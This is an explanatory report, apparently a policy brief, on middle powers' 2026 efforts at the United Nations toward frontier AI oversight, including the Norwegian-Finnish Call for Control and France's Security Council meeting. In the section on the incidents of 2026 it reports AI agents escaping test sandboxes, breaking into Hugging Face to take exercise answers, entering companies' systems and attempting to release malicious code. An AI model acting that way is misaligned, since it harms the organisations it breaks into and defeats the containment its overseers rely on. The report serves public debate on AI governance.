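# Middle-power initiatives for an international agreement on frontier AI safety at the United Nations

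## What is frontier AI, what is a middle power, and what can the United Nations do?

In 2026 several states other than the United States and China began to press at the United Nations for international oversight of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Norway and Finland launched a leaders' statement, France took the subject to the Security Council, Singapore raised the idea of a treaty, and Barbados co-hosted a special summit. None of these countries has a company at the very front of the field. They want a say over models that companies build under other governments' laws, and they are seeking it through the United Nations, which can seldom compel anyone to act.

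### Frontier AI

A general-purpose AI model can write, program, analyse images and do many other tasks, whereas older AI systems did one job each. "Frontier" is a relative term, because a model at the frontier this year falls behind when better ones appear. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) concludes that the term has no agreed definition. It lists definitions based on relative capability, risk and the computing power used in training, as well as the view that the term is hype.

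The best-known definition of frontier AI comes from the commitments that AI companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024. It covers highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses a looser definition, which includes anything no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of tests. A company whose best model trails the leader by six months builds frontier AI under the auditing definition, but arguably not under the Seoul one.

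Legislators often prefer a compute threshold, a limit set by the number of arithmetic operations used in training, because it gives them a number to check. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on AI transparency, sets the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. But *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that developers now get more of their gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, and from extra computing power while the model is running, so the size of the first training run is a weaker guide to capability than it was. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses no fixed thresholds and defines the frontier by capability.

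Diplomats have mostly not defined frontier AI. The Norwegian and Finnish text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), uses the term without defining it. National law is not much clearer. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, found that three-quarters of the binding instruments in their sample do not define general-purpose AI. Definitions appear mainly in guidance and strategy papers, where they have few consequences. A loose term is workable in a leaders' statement, but a treaty that puts duties on particular companies needs a precise definition.

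Few companies build frontier AI, whichever definition is used. Schwab and colleagues place most of the leading models in the United States and China. The American developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, which is based in London but has an American parent. China's include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. The nearest candidates elsewhere are Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada. Both train general-purpose models, but Schwab and colleagues, using outside estimates of training compute, put both below the Californian threshold as of July 2026.

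### Middle power

"Middle power" is an older and less clearly defined term than "frontier AI". Canadian officials introduced it during the negotiations that created the United Nations, as Robertson and Carr (2023) recount in *Is anyone a middle power?*. Canada and Australia wanted a part in post-war decisions and corresponding representation on the Security Council. Their bid failed, but the term remained in use.

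One way to define middle powers is by size, as states below the great powers in wealth, population or arms. In practice, the label has not followed size consistently. Robertson and Carr note that Canada and Australia, which are included, usually rank between eighth and fifteenth among 195 states, well above the middle. Scholars have almost never included Russia, Brazil or Iran, although their economies ranked 11th, 12th and 18th in 2022.

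The most popular definition among scholars is based on behaviour. Andrew Cooper, Richard Higgott and Kim Richard Nossal proposed in 1993 that a middle power works through multilateral institutions, builds coalitions on particular issues and looks for compromise. Jordaan (2003) tried to make the concept less vague by separating traditional middle powers, such as Canada and Norway, from emerging ones, such as Malaysia and South Africa. Robertson and Carr checked the concept's assumptions against six countries (Canada, Australia, South Korea, Indonesia, Turkey and Mexico), found that it no longer distinguished them from other states, and recommended that scholars stop using it. Higgott (2026), who helped propose the 1993 definition, now writes that the picture of middle powers as "good international citizens" was always overstated.

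Higgott's newer account defines middle powers by their position where American and Chinese interests cross. These states hedge between the two, issue by issue. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, applies a similar idea to AI, describing South Korea, Singapore and India as "technological swing states" with enough technical capacity and freedom of movement to delay, align selectively and broker norms between the two rivals. Schwab and colleagues define an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has some leverage over the technology through its market, regional influence or rules. They rejected a test of economic advancement because it would have excluded Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in their sample.

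In this report, a middle power is any state with diplomatic or economic weight other than the United States and China. This positional definition is wide enough to include Russia, Britain and France, which each have a veto in the Security Council. But it fits the people asking for an agreement. Leaders and ministers from twenty states, along with the president of the European Commission, signed the Call for Control when it appeared. The states include Germany, Iceland, Norway, South Africa, Kazakhstan and Kenya. These six are hard to group by size or conduct, but for all of them the strongest AI models come from other countries.

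### What the organs of the United Nations can do

Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly. Under the UN Charter, important questions such as recommendations on peace and security need two-thirds of the votes cast, and other questions need a simple majority. The Assembly may discuss nearly anything, but it can only make recommendations to states. It can make binding decisions about the UN itself, such as setting the budget, electing members of other organs and creating new bodies. In 2025 it created the Scientific Panel, a group of 40 experts on AI, and the Global Dialogue, a forum on AI governance.

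Any member of the General Assembly can introduce a resolution at any time, as Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker (2026) for *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*. No member has a veto. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that this is part of the Assembly's appeal to some governments in the talks on autonomous weapons. Those talks take place mainly in Geneva, in an expert group that works by consensus. After more than ten years, states there still disagree on whether new rules are needed.

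Most drafts go first to one of the Assembly's six main committees, each of which includes every member state. The First Committee deals with disarmament, the Second with economic questions, the Third with human rights and the Sixth with law. A committee debates and votes on the draft, and the full Assembly usually confirms the result. The choice of committee therefore strongly influences whether states treat a subject as a matter of, for example, disarmament, economics or human rights. The two AI resolutions of 2024 went straight to the full Assembly, under an agenda item on economic and social follow-up. Drafts on autonomous weapons go to the First Committee. Bruun and colleagues describe a clear separation within the UN between military and civilian AI.

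The Security Council is the UN body that can give states orders, because all UN members have agreed in the Charter to carry out its decisions. It has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten members elected for two years. A substantive decision needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from a permanent member; an abstention does not block it. Once the Council finds a threat to the peace, it can impose sanctions or authorise force. It has also occasionally made general rules for all states. In 2004, through resolution 1540, it required every state to pass legislation to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state groups.

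In theory, the Security Council could require every state to control its frontier AI developers. In practice, such a measure would need at least the acquiescence of the United States and China, which have jurisdiction over most of those developers. But the veto does not apply to procedural votes, so a permanent member cannot easily stop the Council from discussing AI. Britain convened a formal Council meeting on AI in 2023, the United States in 2024 and South Korea in September 2025. According to Bruun and colleagues, the South Korean meeting was not intended to produce a decision.

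The Secretary-General heads the UN's staff and can bring any threat to peace before the Security Council under the Charter. By custom, the office also has wide freedom to convene meetings and make proposals. António Guterres set up an advisory body on AI in 2023 and later recommended the members of the Scientific Panel, whom the Assembly then appointed. The Secretary-General cannot legislate, however. In May 2025 Guterres called for a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, but states continued their talks as before.

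### From statement to treaty

Governments that want to commit themselves on AI have four main instruments to choose from, in rising order of legal force.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | How states adopt it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' statement | Nobody in law; the signatories have given their word | A few governments write it and others add their names | Embarrassment |
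| Summit declaration | Nobody in law; the governments that endorse it make a political commitment | Delegations negotiate a text, and each decides whether to join | Criticism, and awkward questions at the next summit |
| Assembly resolution | No state, apart from the UN's internal business | By majority vote, or without a vote if nobody asks for one | No penalty; the Assembly can request reports and return to the subject |
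| Treaty | Only the states that join it | Negotiation, signature, ratification at home, then entry into force once enough states have joined | A breach of international law; other parties can demand reparation, suspend the treaty if the breach is serious, or go to court where both sides have accepted one |

The Call for Control is the least binding kind of commitment. Individual office-holders signed it, others can still sign, and a signatory's successor could drop it without breaking any law.

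Summit declarations involve more negotiation but are almost as easy to abandon. Britain began the series of AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 states and the European Union endorsed a declaration on identifying AI risks. When France hosted the Paris summit in February 2025, 62 states, including China, signed the final text, as did the European Union and the African Union. The United States and Britain refused, with Britain citing national security and "global governance".

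A treaty is different because a party that breaks it has broken the law. But it binds only the states that join it. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of European states, adopted the first binding international agreement on AI in May 2024. Eleven states from outside the organisation took part in the negotiations, and Schwab and colleagues note that none of them was African. Treaties can also be negotiated outside the UN. Governments that lost patience with consensus did this for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions.

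### The two resolutions of 2024

The UN General Assembly's first two resolutions on AI were led by the United States and China respectively. The Assembly adopted the American one, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), on 21 March 2024. In it, member states resolved to promote trustworthy AI in support of the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030. They called for helping developing countries with infrastructure, skills and funding, and for an end to uses of AI that cannot comply with human rights law.

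The resolution's long list of measures for states to encourage includes two that resemble parts of the 2026 initiatives: testing for risks before deployment, and ways for users and outsiders to report AI incidents. The wording is mild, asking states only to "encourage" these measures in line with their own priorities. The risks in the preamble include discrimination, damage to privacy, accidents and malicious actors, but not loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), a note from the American Society of International Law, observes that the text contains goals and principles but no rules, and starts no process towards a treaty.

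China's resolution followed on 1 July. The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) is about the gap between rich and poor countries. It asks for financing, training, joint research and the transfer of technology, and it requests a report from the Secretary-General on the difficulties developing countries face. It also calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI, and China's ambassador, Fu Cong, made clear that this was aimed at American restrictions. Lederer (2024), in *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*, reports that Fu used a press conference to attack a proposed American rule restricting investment in Chinese AI and chips.

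The United States still supported the Chinese text, as China had co-sponsored the American one, and the Assembly adopted both without a vote. A resolution can pass this way if no state objects strongly enough to ask for a vote, and the drafters had removed most reasons to object. Neither text is binding. Technology is to be transferred "on mutually agreed terms", so its owners can refuse. Both texts exclude military AI, which a senior American official called "a purposeful choice" in pursuit of consensus, according to FedScoop's *UN passes first standalone AI resolution*. The same official described more than three months of work, thousands of edits and comments from 120 countries.

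Both texts also appealed to the developing states that make up most of the Assembly, because they open by resolving to bridge the digital divides between and within countries. Neither text required any state to give anything up, so the consensus of 2024 is weak evidence that the two superpowers would accept inspections or limits on their own companies. The American position has since hardened. In September 2025 the United States stayed away from the launch of the Global Dialogue.

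## Why did middle powers bring frontier AI to the United Nations?

In 2022, five delegations mentioned AI in the General Assembly's annual debate, where national leaders speak. In September 2026, 128 of 194 speakers did, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a review of the week by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. Wider use of AI would have caused some of that growth on its own, but the governments that asked for international oversight had more specific reasons. Models built abroad could harm them, they had no part in decisions about those models, and they depended on foreign suppliers. They also had grounds to fear that the United States and China would settle the rules between themselves.

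### The motives

Ministers were describing their countries' exposure to AI a year before the 2026 initiatives. In September 2025 Iceland's foreign minister addressed the Security Council for the five Nordic countries, which include Norway and Finland. The *Joint Nordic Statement* (Permanent Mission of Iceland to the UN, 2025) warns that people already use AI to manipulate information in ways that threaten the stability of Nordic societies. It asks for guaranteed human control over AI and for Council support for regulation. It pays particular attention to war and does not mention frontier models. Australia's foreign minister, Penny Wong, raised a similar worry in her *Statement to the UN Security Council Open Debate* (2025), warning of deceptive content "almost indistinguishable from reality".

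These ministers mostly described harm from people misusing AI. By the summer of 2026, governments also had to think about AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) doing damage nobody had asked for.

The second motive is that middle powers have no say in how frontier AI is developed. A state can regulate how companies sell AI on its own territory, but companies elsewhere decide what to train, how to test it and when to release it. Nighat Dad, a former member of the Scientific Panel, told Stokel-Walker that the power to slow AI development lies with a few companies and their host governments. Dad thinks the UN can keep everyone else from being "simply the track that the AI race is run on". According to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, conceded to the Security Council that the most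 important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". The General Assembly does give countries without frontier developers an equal vote.

Dependence on foreign AI worries poorer countries most. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said in November 2026 that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. A government that only buys access to foreign models has to accept the supplier's prices and safeguards, and the supplier can withdraw the service. People worried about dependence want more countries to have powerful models, which conflicts with the first two motives because people worried about accidents may want fewer such models in fewer hands.

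The fear of a settlement between the United States and China is harder to document because the evidence for it is largely circumstantial. The Center on International Cooperation lists a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents among the developments around the September 2026 meetings. Such a deal could make everyone safer, but it would give other countries no right to see what the two sides tell each other and no say in which incidents count. France's position is at least consistent with this worry. Its UN ambassador, Jérôme Bonnafont, told the Council in November that no state or company can act alone (Kilani, 2026, *La France appelle à un encadrement international renforcé de l'intelligence artificielle*).

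### The incidents of 2026

On 9 July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from the isolated environment where the company was testing them. They broke into Hugging Face, a French-American platform where developers share AI models and data, and took the answers to the exercise they were supposed to solve. Jean-Noël Barrot, France's foreign minister, dates the intrusion to 9–13 July in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). According to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026), Hugging Face's forensic timeline lists about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days.

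These facts are well supported. OpenAI has acknowledged the breach, the victim has its own record of it, and the UN's Scientific Panel described it in a brief on AI agents. The breach shows that containment failed for five days, but it is much weaker evidence of a lasting loss of control.

OpenAI has confirmed that its agents were also involved in an earlier incident in May at RubyGems, a service that distributes software components. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has reported four cases in which Claude reached other organisations' real systems during similar tests. Barrot writes that in one series of accidents, versions of Claude that were supposed to have no internet access entered a company's systems without permission and tried to release malicious code.

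Australia added a case in which the victim was a government. On 23 September, the day the Security Council met, the Australian prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. The Center on International Cooperation reports the incident in one sentence and does not say whether the agent took or altered anything, or whether individual patients' records were involved.

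These cases made the first motive much more concrete. France and Australia could now point to victims on their own side, a platform with French roots and a public database. Barrot concluded that promises were not enough, because the accidents happened after the companies had promised to secure their models better. He also said it would be naive to assume that the list of incidents was complete, because governments knew only about those someone had told them of. This second point supports incident reporting even if the known cases did little harm.

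People who accept the facts disagree about whether to describe the agents in human terms, though a regulator would need the same records either way. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the Scientific Panel, told the Council that the agents had taken actions "that would be crimes if committed by a human". Clément Delangue, who runs the company that the agents broke into, told the same meeting that describing AI in human terms feeds public fear and should not drive decisions. However, he did not play down the breach, and he used it to argue for stricter disclosure.

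### The companies' calls to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on developers to "pace the frontier", which means slowing development until safety work and independent oversight catch up. According to Stokel-Walker, Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said they backed the idea but did not help work out the details. Before this, frontier companies had tended to tell governments to act quickly on AI but not to do anything that would slow it down.

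The companies' calls for a slower pace helped governments that wanted oversight, because it became harder to dismiss the idea as coming from people who do not understand the technology. Boursorama's *IA* (2026) reports that a French diplomatic source said on 14 September that the Security Council would probably meet on AI the following week. France then brought Altman and Amodei before the Council, where they had to make their case to governments on the record. Barrot writes that he summoned them, but the Council's rules provide for inviting outside speakers, and nothing obliged either executive to come. He gave the accidents as the reason for the meeting, and the companies' calls seem to have helped more with its timing and audience than with the argument for it.

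There are reasons to be sceptical of the companies. Tony Oweke, the former adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that tech companies kept asking governments to work together on AI safety but had not taken part in any meaningful way when the UN discussed it. He thought their calls would add political momentum but were unlikely to change anything material at the UN in the short run. Bengio told the Council that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had validated the evidence of dangerous behaviour.

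Bengio disputed the claim that competition leaves the companies no choice. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he said, according to Stanciuc's report. Each company could slow down on its own, since no law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to train its next model on schedule. But a company that did so might lose the lead to a rival with weaker safeguards. An international rule would bind the rivals too, which is why the executives' position was convenient for middle powers. The United States representative, however, told the Council that rapid progress was no reason to pause.

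### France's meeting of 23 September

The presidency of the Security Council rotates monthly among its 15 members, and the president can propose subjects and organise meetings. France held the presidency in September 2026, when national leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. France called a ministerial meeting on "Artificial Intelligence and International Security", which Barrot chaired. Altman and Bengio spoke in the chamber, and Amodei and Delangue joined by video. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control.

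France had to explain why frontier AI belonged in the Security Council. The Charter makes the Council responsible for international peace and security, and software failures do not obviously qualify. According to the Center on International Cooperation's summary, France argued that AI makes it easier to obtain dual-use expertise, meaning knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses, in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. If AI gives more people the ability to attack other countries, it affects international security even when the model works as intended.

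Resolution 1540, the Council's 2004 order on weapons of mass destruction, is a good precedent for this argument. France could argue that a model that helps a non-state group make such a weapon raises much the same problem.

Barrot also argues in the article, citing the summer's accidents, that models can act outside the limits their designers set, and that this threat is real and serious enough for the Council to take up. Resolution 1540 is a less useful parallel here because nobody need intend any harm. A closer one is the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, which the Council declared a threat to international peace and security in 2014. But Ebola had killed thousands of people by then, while the AI incidents of 2026 involved break-ins and stolen test answers, so the case for treating loss of control as a threat to peace depends much more on what later models might do.

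As chair, Barrot asked states to write common rules within the UN and to strengthen oversight. According to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026), a Chinese news report of the meeting, his central principle was that AI's capabilities should grow no faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. Britain's foreign secretary supported regulation, called for transparency from AI companies, and said countries would get the full benefits of AI only with such measures. The large powers disagreed more. The United States warned against a drift towards global governance, China asked for cooperation that gives development and security equal weight, and Russia wanted each state to decide on its own controls.

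### What the speakers proposed

The four invited speakers disagreed about much, but all wanted better reporting of AI incidents. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes their proposals. Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting mechanism. Altman wanted fast and accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure to warn each other of new vulnerabilities. Amodei proposed a notification system for incidents significant to global security. Delangue suggested making companies share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did.

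These duties are quite different. Amodei's version would cover only incidents above a high threshold, and it is not clear that the July breach would meet it, because the victim was a private company and the agents were after test answers. Delangue's version would have produced the full record of that breach. It would also require companies to hand over material they may regard as commercially sensitive and attackers might learn from.

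Altman and Amodei both called for common standards for testing models. Altman wanted them for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, and Amodei wanted them specifically for testing for misuse and loss of control. Amodei also proposed systems of evaluation and verification, so that states could judge for themselves what a frontier model can do and check whether others are keeping their commitments. This is probably the most valuable of these proposals for a country without a frontier developer, because with standards alone it would have to rely on what a company or a foreign government chose to report.

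The speakers differed more on limits to development. Altman said companies should not build a system unless they can provide strong evidence that it can be aligned (made to pursue the goals people intend), monitored and kept safe. This principle is demanding, but it does not specify who judges the evidence. Bengio proposed licensing frontier AI, which would take the final decision away from the company. He also wanted international agreements to promote technical methods that make AI safe by design, and said that no country alone can contain the dangers of catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control.

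Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. States would find this ban easy to accept, partly because most are already parties to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which forbids them to develop such weapons by any method. A new ban could still be useful if it required governments to make companies block such uses of AI. Earlier that month, Amodei had called for slower AI development, but Amodei's three areas for cooperation, as Xinhua reports them, did not include an agreement to slow it.

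Delangue thought the main danger was unequal access to powerful AI, both between attackers and defenders and between a few countries and the rest, and he recommended more open-source tools. Open-source AI appeals to governments worried about dependence, but it is hard to combine with licensing, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, even if its developer loses its licence. Delangue's company, Hugging Face, also has a commercial interest in sharing models openly, just as large companies that can afford to comply with a licensing system might benefit from one.

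### The meetings of 2023 and 2025

France was building on the formal meetings that Britain, the United States and South Korea had convened since 2023. It had also co-hosted an informal meeting on AI with Greece and South Korea in April 2025, according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The British, South Korean and French meetings compare as follows.

| | July 2023 | September 2025 | September 2026 |
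|---|---|---|---|
| Convened by | Britain | South Korea | France |
| Chair | James Cleverly, foreign secretary | Lee Jae Myung, president | Jean-Noël Barrot, foreign minister |
| Subject | Opportunities and risks of AI for peace and security | AI and international security in general, including weapons | Safety of the most capable models, including loss of control |
| Outside speakers | Jack Clark of Anthropic; Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Yoshua Bengio; Yejin Choi of Stanford University | Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Delangue |

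The British meeting was introductory. Cleverly told members that AI would "fundamentally alter every aspect of human life", and ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence* reports that China compared the technology to a runaway horse while the United States warned against its use for censorship and repression. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, also took part. In 2026, by contrast, the chief executives came themselves, after their companies' models had caused the incidents under discussion.

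South Korea's meeting was an open debate, so countries without a Council seat could speak. This allowed the Nordic countries and Australia to put their views on record. Lee recalled that the UN's central concern at its founding was how to manage nuclear weapons. The concept note, quoted in the United Nations' *(resumed) Open debate of the Security Council*, sets out a broad agenda that covers generative models, decision-support systems and AI-enabled weapons.

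Bengio briefed that meeting too, and the warnings were much the same as in 2026. The United Nations' *10005th Meeting (PM)* records a briefing on loss of human control, malicious use in biological and cyber attacks, and the concentration of economic, political or military power. In 2025 loss of control was one of many risks listed, and experts were still forecasting it. A year later Bengio could describe agents that had escaped from their tests, and France made loss of control the reason for that year's meeting.

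### What the Council adopted, and the veto

Xinhua's reports of the French meeting mention speeches but no vote on a text. The British and South Korean meetings had also ended without a resolution. According to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, four Council members (Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece) issued a joint statement on AI and security on 31 December 2025, but not on behalf of the Council.

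France could call the meeting because the veto does not cover procedural decisions, but it does cover a resolution requiring states to license or test frontier models. The United States had just told the Council that it opposed global governance of AI, Russia wanted controls to remain national, and either could veto such a resolution. They could also block a presidential statement, a weaker, non-binding text, because all 15 Council members have to agree to it.

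Some measures could still avoid a veto. A resolution confined to keeping AI-assisted biological weapons away from non-state groups would resemble resolution 1540, require little of the large powers and leave the pace of AI development unchanged. However, it would not address agents that escape from a company's tests.

France's veto is of limited use here because it can block a resolution but cannot pass one. Most middle powers have no veto, and an elected term on the Security Council lets them preside over it for only a month or two. On 9 November, France launched the Paris Call for AI safety, through which it promoted common standards.

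The Council returned to AI on 24 November, in an open debate on resolving conflicts during rapid technological change. Guterres asked states to agree on common baselines for frontier AI and common methods of verifying its risks, and said that the companies must be accountable, as makers of aircraft and medicines are. But according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he wants states to use the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel for this. Both were created by the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Norway and Finland had also avoided the veto with their Call for Control, launched two days before the French meeting, because it needed only the signatures of leaders who agreed with it.

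## What does the Norwegian and Finnish call for control ask for?

The Call for Control has fewer than 250 words before the signatures. The version that the President of the Republic of Finland published on 21 September 2026 has a short preamble, followed by one request to companies, one to governments and regional organisations, and one to UN member states. Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, and Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, gathered support for it partly by text message. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, a Wall Street Journal article (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026), reports that Støre asked Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, to join and received the answer "Of course. We're in" within ten minutes.

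The preamble says that AI systems have recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems, which fits the summer's incidents, though it names no company. It also says AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". The call's language is milder than the publicity around it. President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), the Finnish press release for the launch, cites the UN Secretary-General's view that uncontrolled AI is one of three existential risks to humanity, while the call refers to "serious risks to safety and security". The call also does not ask for a slowdown. Støre said at the launch that development should go no faster than people can control, but the call mentions only that scientists and executives are worried about the pace.

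### What it asks of companies

The leaders want companies to develop "transparent safety protocols", which are procedures for deciding how to test a model and what to do about the results. These should include "mandatory pre-deployment testing", meaning tests before a model reaches users, and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks.

The call asks for mandatory testing, but it is unclear who would make it mandatory. The request is addressed to companies, so a developer could arguably satisfy it by writing a testing rule into its own protocol, and could change the rule later. A legal duty would need legislation, which the call does not mention.

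Some signatories already have a law of this kind. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. Norway belongs to the European single market but not to the EU, and it is still preparing its own AI legislation, according to *Europe's AI Delay Reaches Norway* (Teige, 2026). On 30 October its government opened a consultation on recent changes to the EU act, but the consultation itself does not change any Norwegian rules. Norway therefore could not yet enforce the call's first request at home.

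"Sufficient access" is open to interpretation too. An evaluator who can only type questions into the public version of a model will mostly learn how well its safeguards work. To find out what the model could do otherwise, the evaluator needs a version without safeguards. An evaluator could cite the call's wording to argue for this, but would have nobody to appeal to if the company refused. The call also does not require a company to hold back a model that does badly in the tests.

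A rule requiring tests before release would not have prevented OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face in July, because OpenAI was testing them at the time. A safety protocol that covered how securely a company runs its tests might have prevented the breach, but the call lets companies decide what their protocols contain.

### What it asks of governments

The call asks governments and regional organisations to develop and coordinate common standards, strengthen transparency, and ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and "trusted evaluation". Common standards would let one government rely on tests done in another country.

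Transparency includes "shared reporting of serious safety incidents". The call does not define a serious incident or say who should receive the reports. A government that told only three allies about a breach would fit this wording, even if every other country using the same model did not know about it.

"Ensure" is a demanding word because it requires a result. For Kenya to have access to trusted evaluation, somebody has to pay for staff and computing time, or lend them. The call names no donor and no sum. It also promises countries help in judging AI models, not access to the models themselves.

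Most of the signatories lead governments, but in this request they call for "governments" to act and never say that their own will. The phrases "we commit" and "we will" do not appear in the text.

### What it asks of UN member states

Under the call, member states should first "build on existing international mechanisms", presumably including the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, though it names neither. They should then "explore creating an international institution". This commits them to very little, since a government could discuss the idea, decide against it and still have met the request. A General Assembly resolution asking the Secretary-General to report on the options would be a more serious start.

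The institution would be able to set standards, "enable verification" and call states to a meeting when AI models cross capability thresholds. Enabling verification could mean anything from publishing methods to sending inspectors, and working out how to check compliance at all is a hard technical problem. The text would not give the institution the power to license a model, order a company to stop training or penalise a government.

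The meetings would also depend on the first request. An institution would not know when to call a meeting unless it had access to competent tests and their reported results, because only these can show that a model has crossed a capability threshold.

Carney has a related idea for a global "technology stability" body that would help set norms and constraints, according to Zeff and colleagues. The call does not mention this idea. It also leaves open whether the institution it proposes should be part of the UN or only have the support of UN members.

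### Did the leaders call for binding oversight?

Several news reports made the call sound firmer than it is. An AFP report in The Jakarta Post, *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), says the leaders "urged binding safety measures". The call does not use the word "binding". AFP's paraphrase is fair if "mandatory" testing means testing required by law, but the call does not specify this, and nothing else in it would be binding.

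The leaders asked UN members to explore a UN-backed body, but the full headline of Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) says that they "seek UN-backed body". Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) is closer, saying that states should "consider establishing" a body. However, it says the body would verify compliance, while the call uses the looser phrase "enable verification".

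The biggest change is in a fact box from the Norwegian news agency NTB, which the broadcaster NRK included in its launch-day report, *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026). In NTB's version, the institution could summon states that cross the limits. In the English text, the institution brings states together when models cross thresholds. NTB's version suggests a hearing for offending states, which the signatories did not propose.

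The leaders' own comments probably added to the confusion. In the Finnish press release, Stubb encourages UN members to act so that the world has international bodies that can set standards, monitor their verification and convene states. He does not say "explore". The release also lists independent auditing among the requests, but the word "auditing" does not appear in the English text. Reports of a demand for oversight therefore describe Stubb's aims fairly well, but the other signatories signed something weaker.

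### Who signed

The states on the launch list come from more of the world than the "club of Western presidents and prime ministers" that Zeff and colleagues describe, but more than half of them are European.

| Region | States on the list at launch |
|---|---|
| Europe | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain |
| Middle East, with Türkiye | Bahrain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
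| Africa | Kenya, South Africa |
| Rest of Asia | Kazakhstan, Singapore |
| North America | Canada |
| Oceania | Australia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | None |

No South Asian country was on the list either. Neither was Barbados, which later co-hosted a special summit on AI. Sweden was the only Nordic country missing.

None of these states is home to a frontier developer, although a state-backed institute in the United Arab Emirates trains the Falcon models. The Netherlands has a different kind of influence because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. The call contains no threat to use such assets to press the United States and China, and whether middle powers could do so is a separate question.

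The signatories are better placed to test models than to build them. Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the European Commission were founding members of an international network of AI safety institutes in 2024. Smaller signatories such as Moldova and Iceland would have to rely largely on other countries' evaluators, so they have a direct interest in the second request.

Ursula von der Leyen's signature may be the most useful, because she is president of the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Those rules apply to American and Chinese companies that sell in the EU. No other signatory has comparable legal powers over the companies that the first request addresses.

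The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September, according to Stanciuc. Russia was not on the launch list either, so the call began without any permanent member of the Security Council. Not signing did not always mean opposing international rules. France was about to chair its own Council meeting on AI, and British prime minister Andy Burnham said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, a group of large economies.

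### Why the counts differ

The launch list has 22 names but only 20 states, because Finland's president and its prime minister, Petteri Orpo, both signed, and von der Leyen represents the Commission. The Finnish press release gives the total as "22 leaders from 20 countries", which is the right number of leaders but omits that one of them does not represent a country.

A day later, Stanciuc counted 21 countries and the Commission. Another country may have joined overnight, since the call was open to further leaders. But the launch list also had 21 names besides von der Leyen's, so the count may include Finland twice. By late October, AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reported 22 countries and the Commission as signatories.

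The most recent total is about 30 countries, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026), a Slovak news report of 2 November that names Norway, Canada and South Africa and mentions several EU members. So the call gained roughly ten countries in six weeks. Thirty is still less than a sixth of the UN's membership, and a simple majority in the General Assembly would take 97 if every state voted.

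### The follow-up

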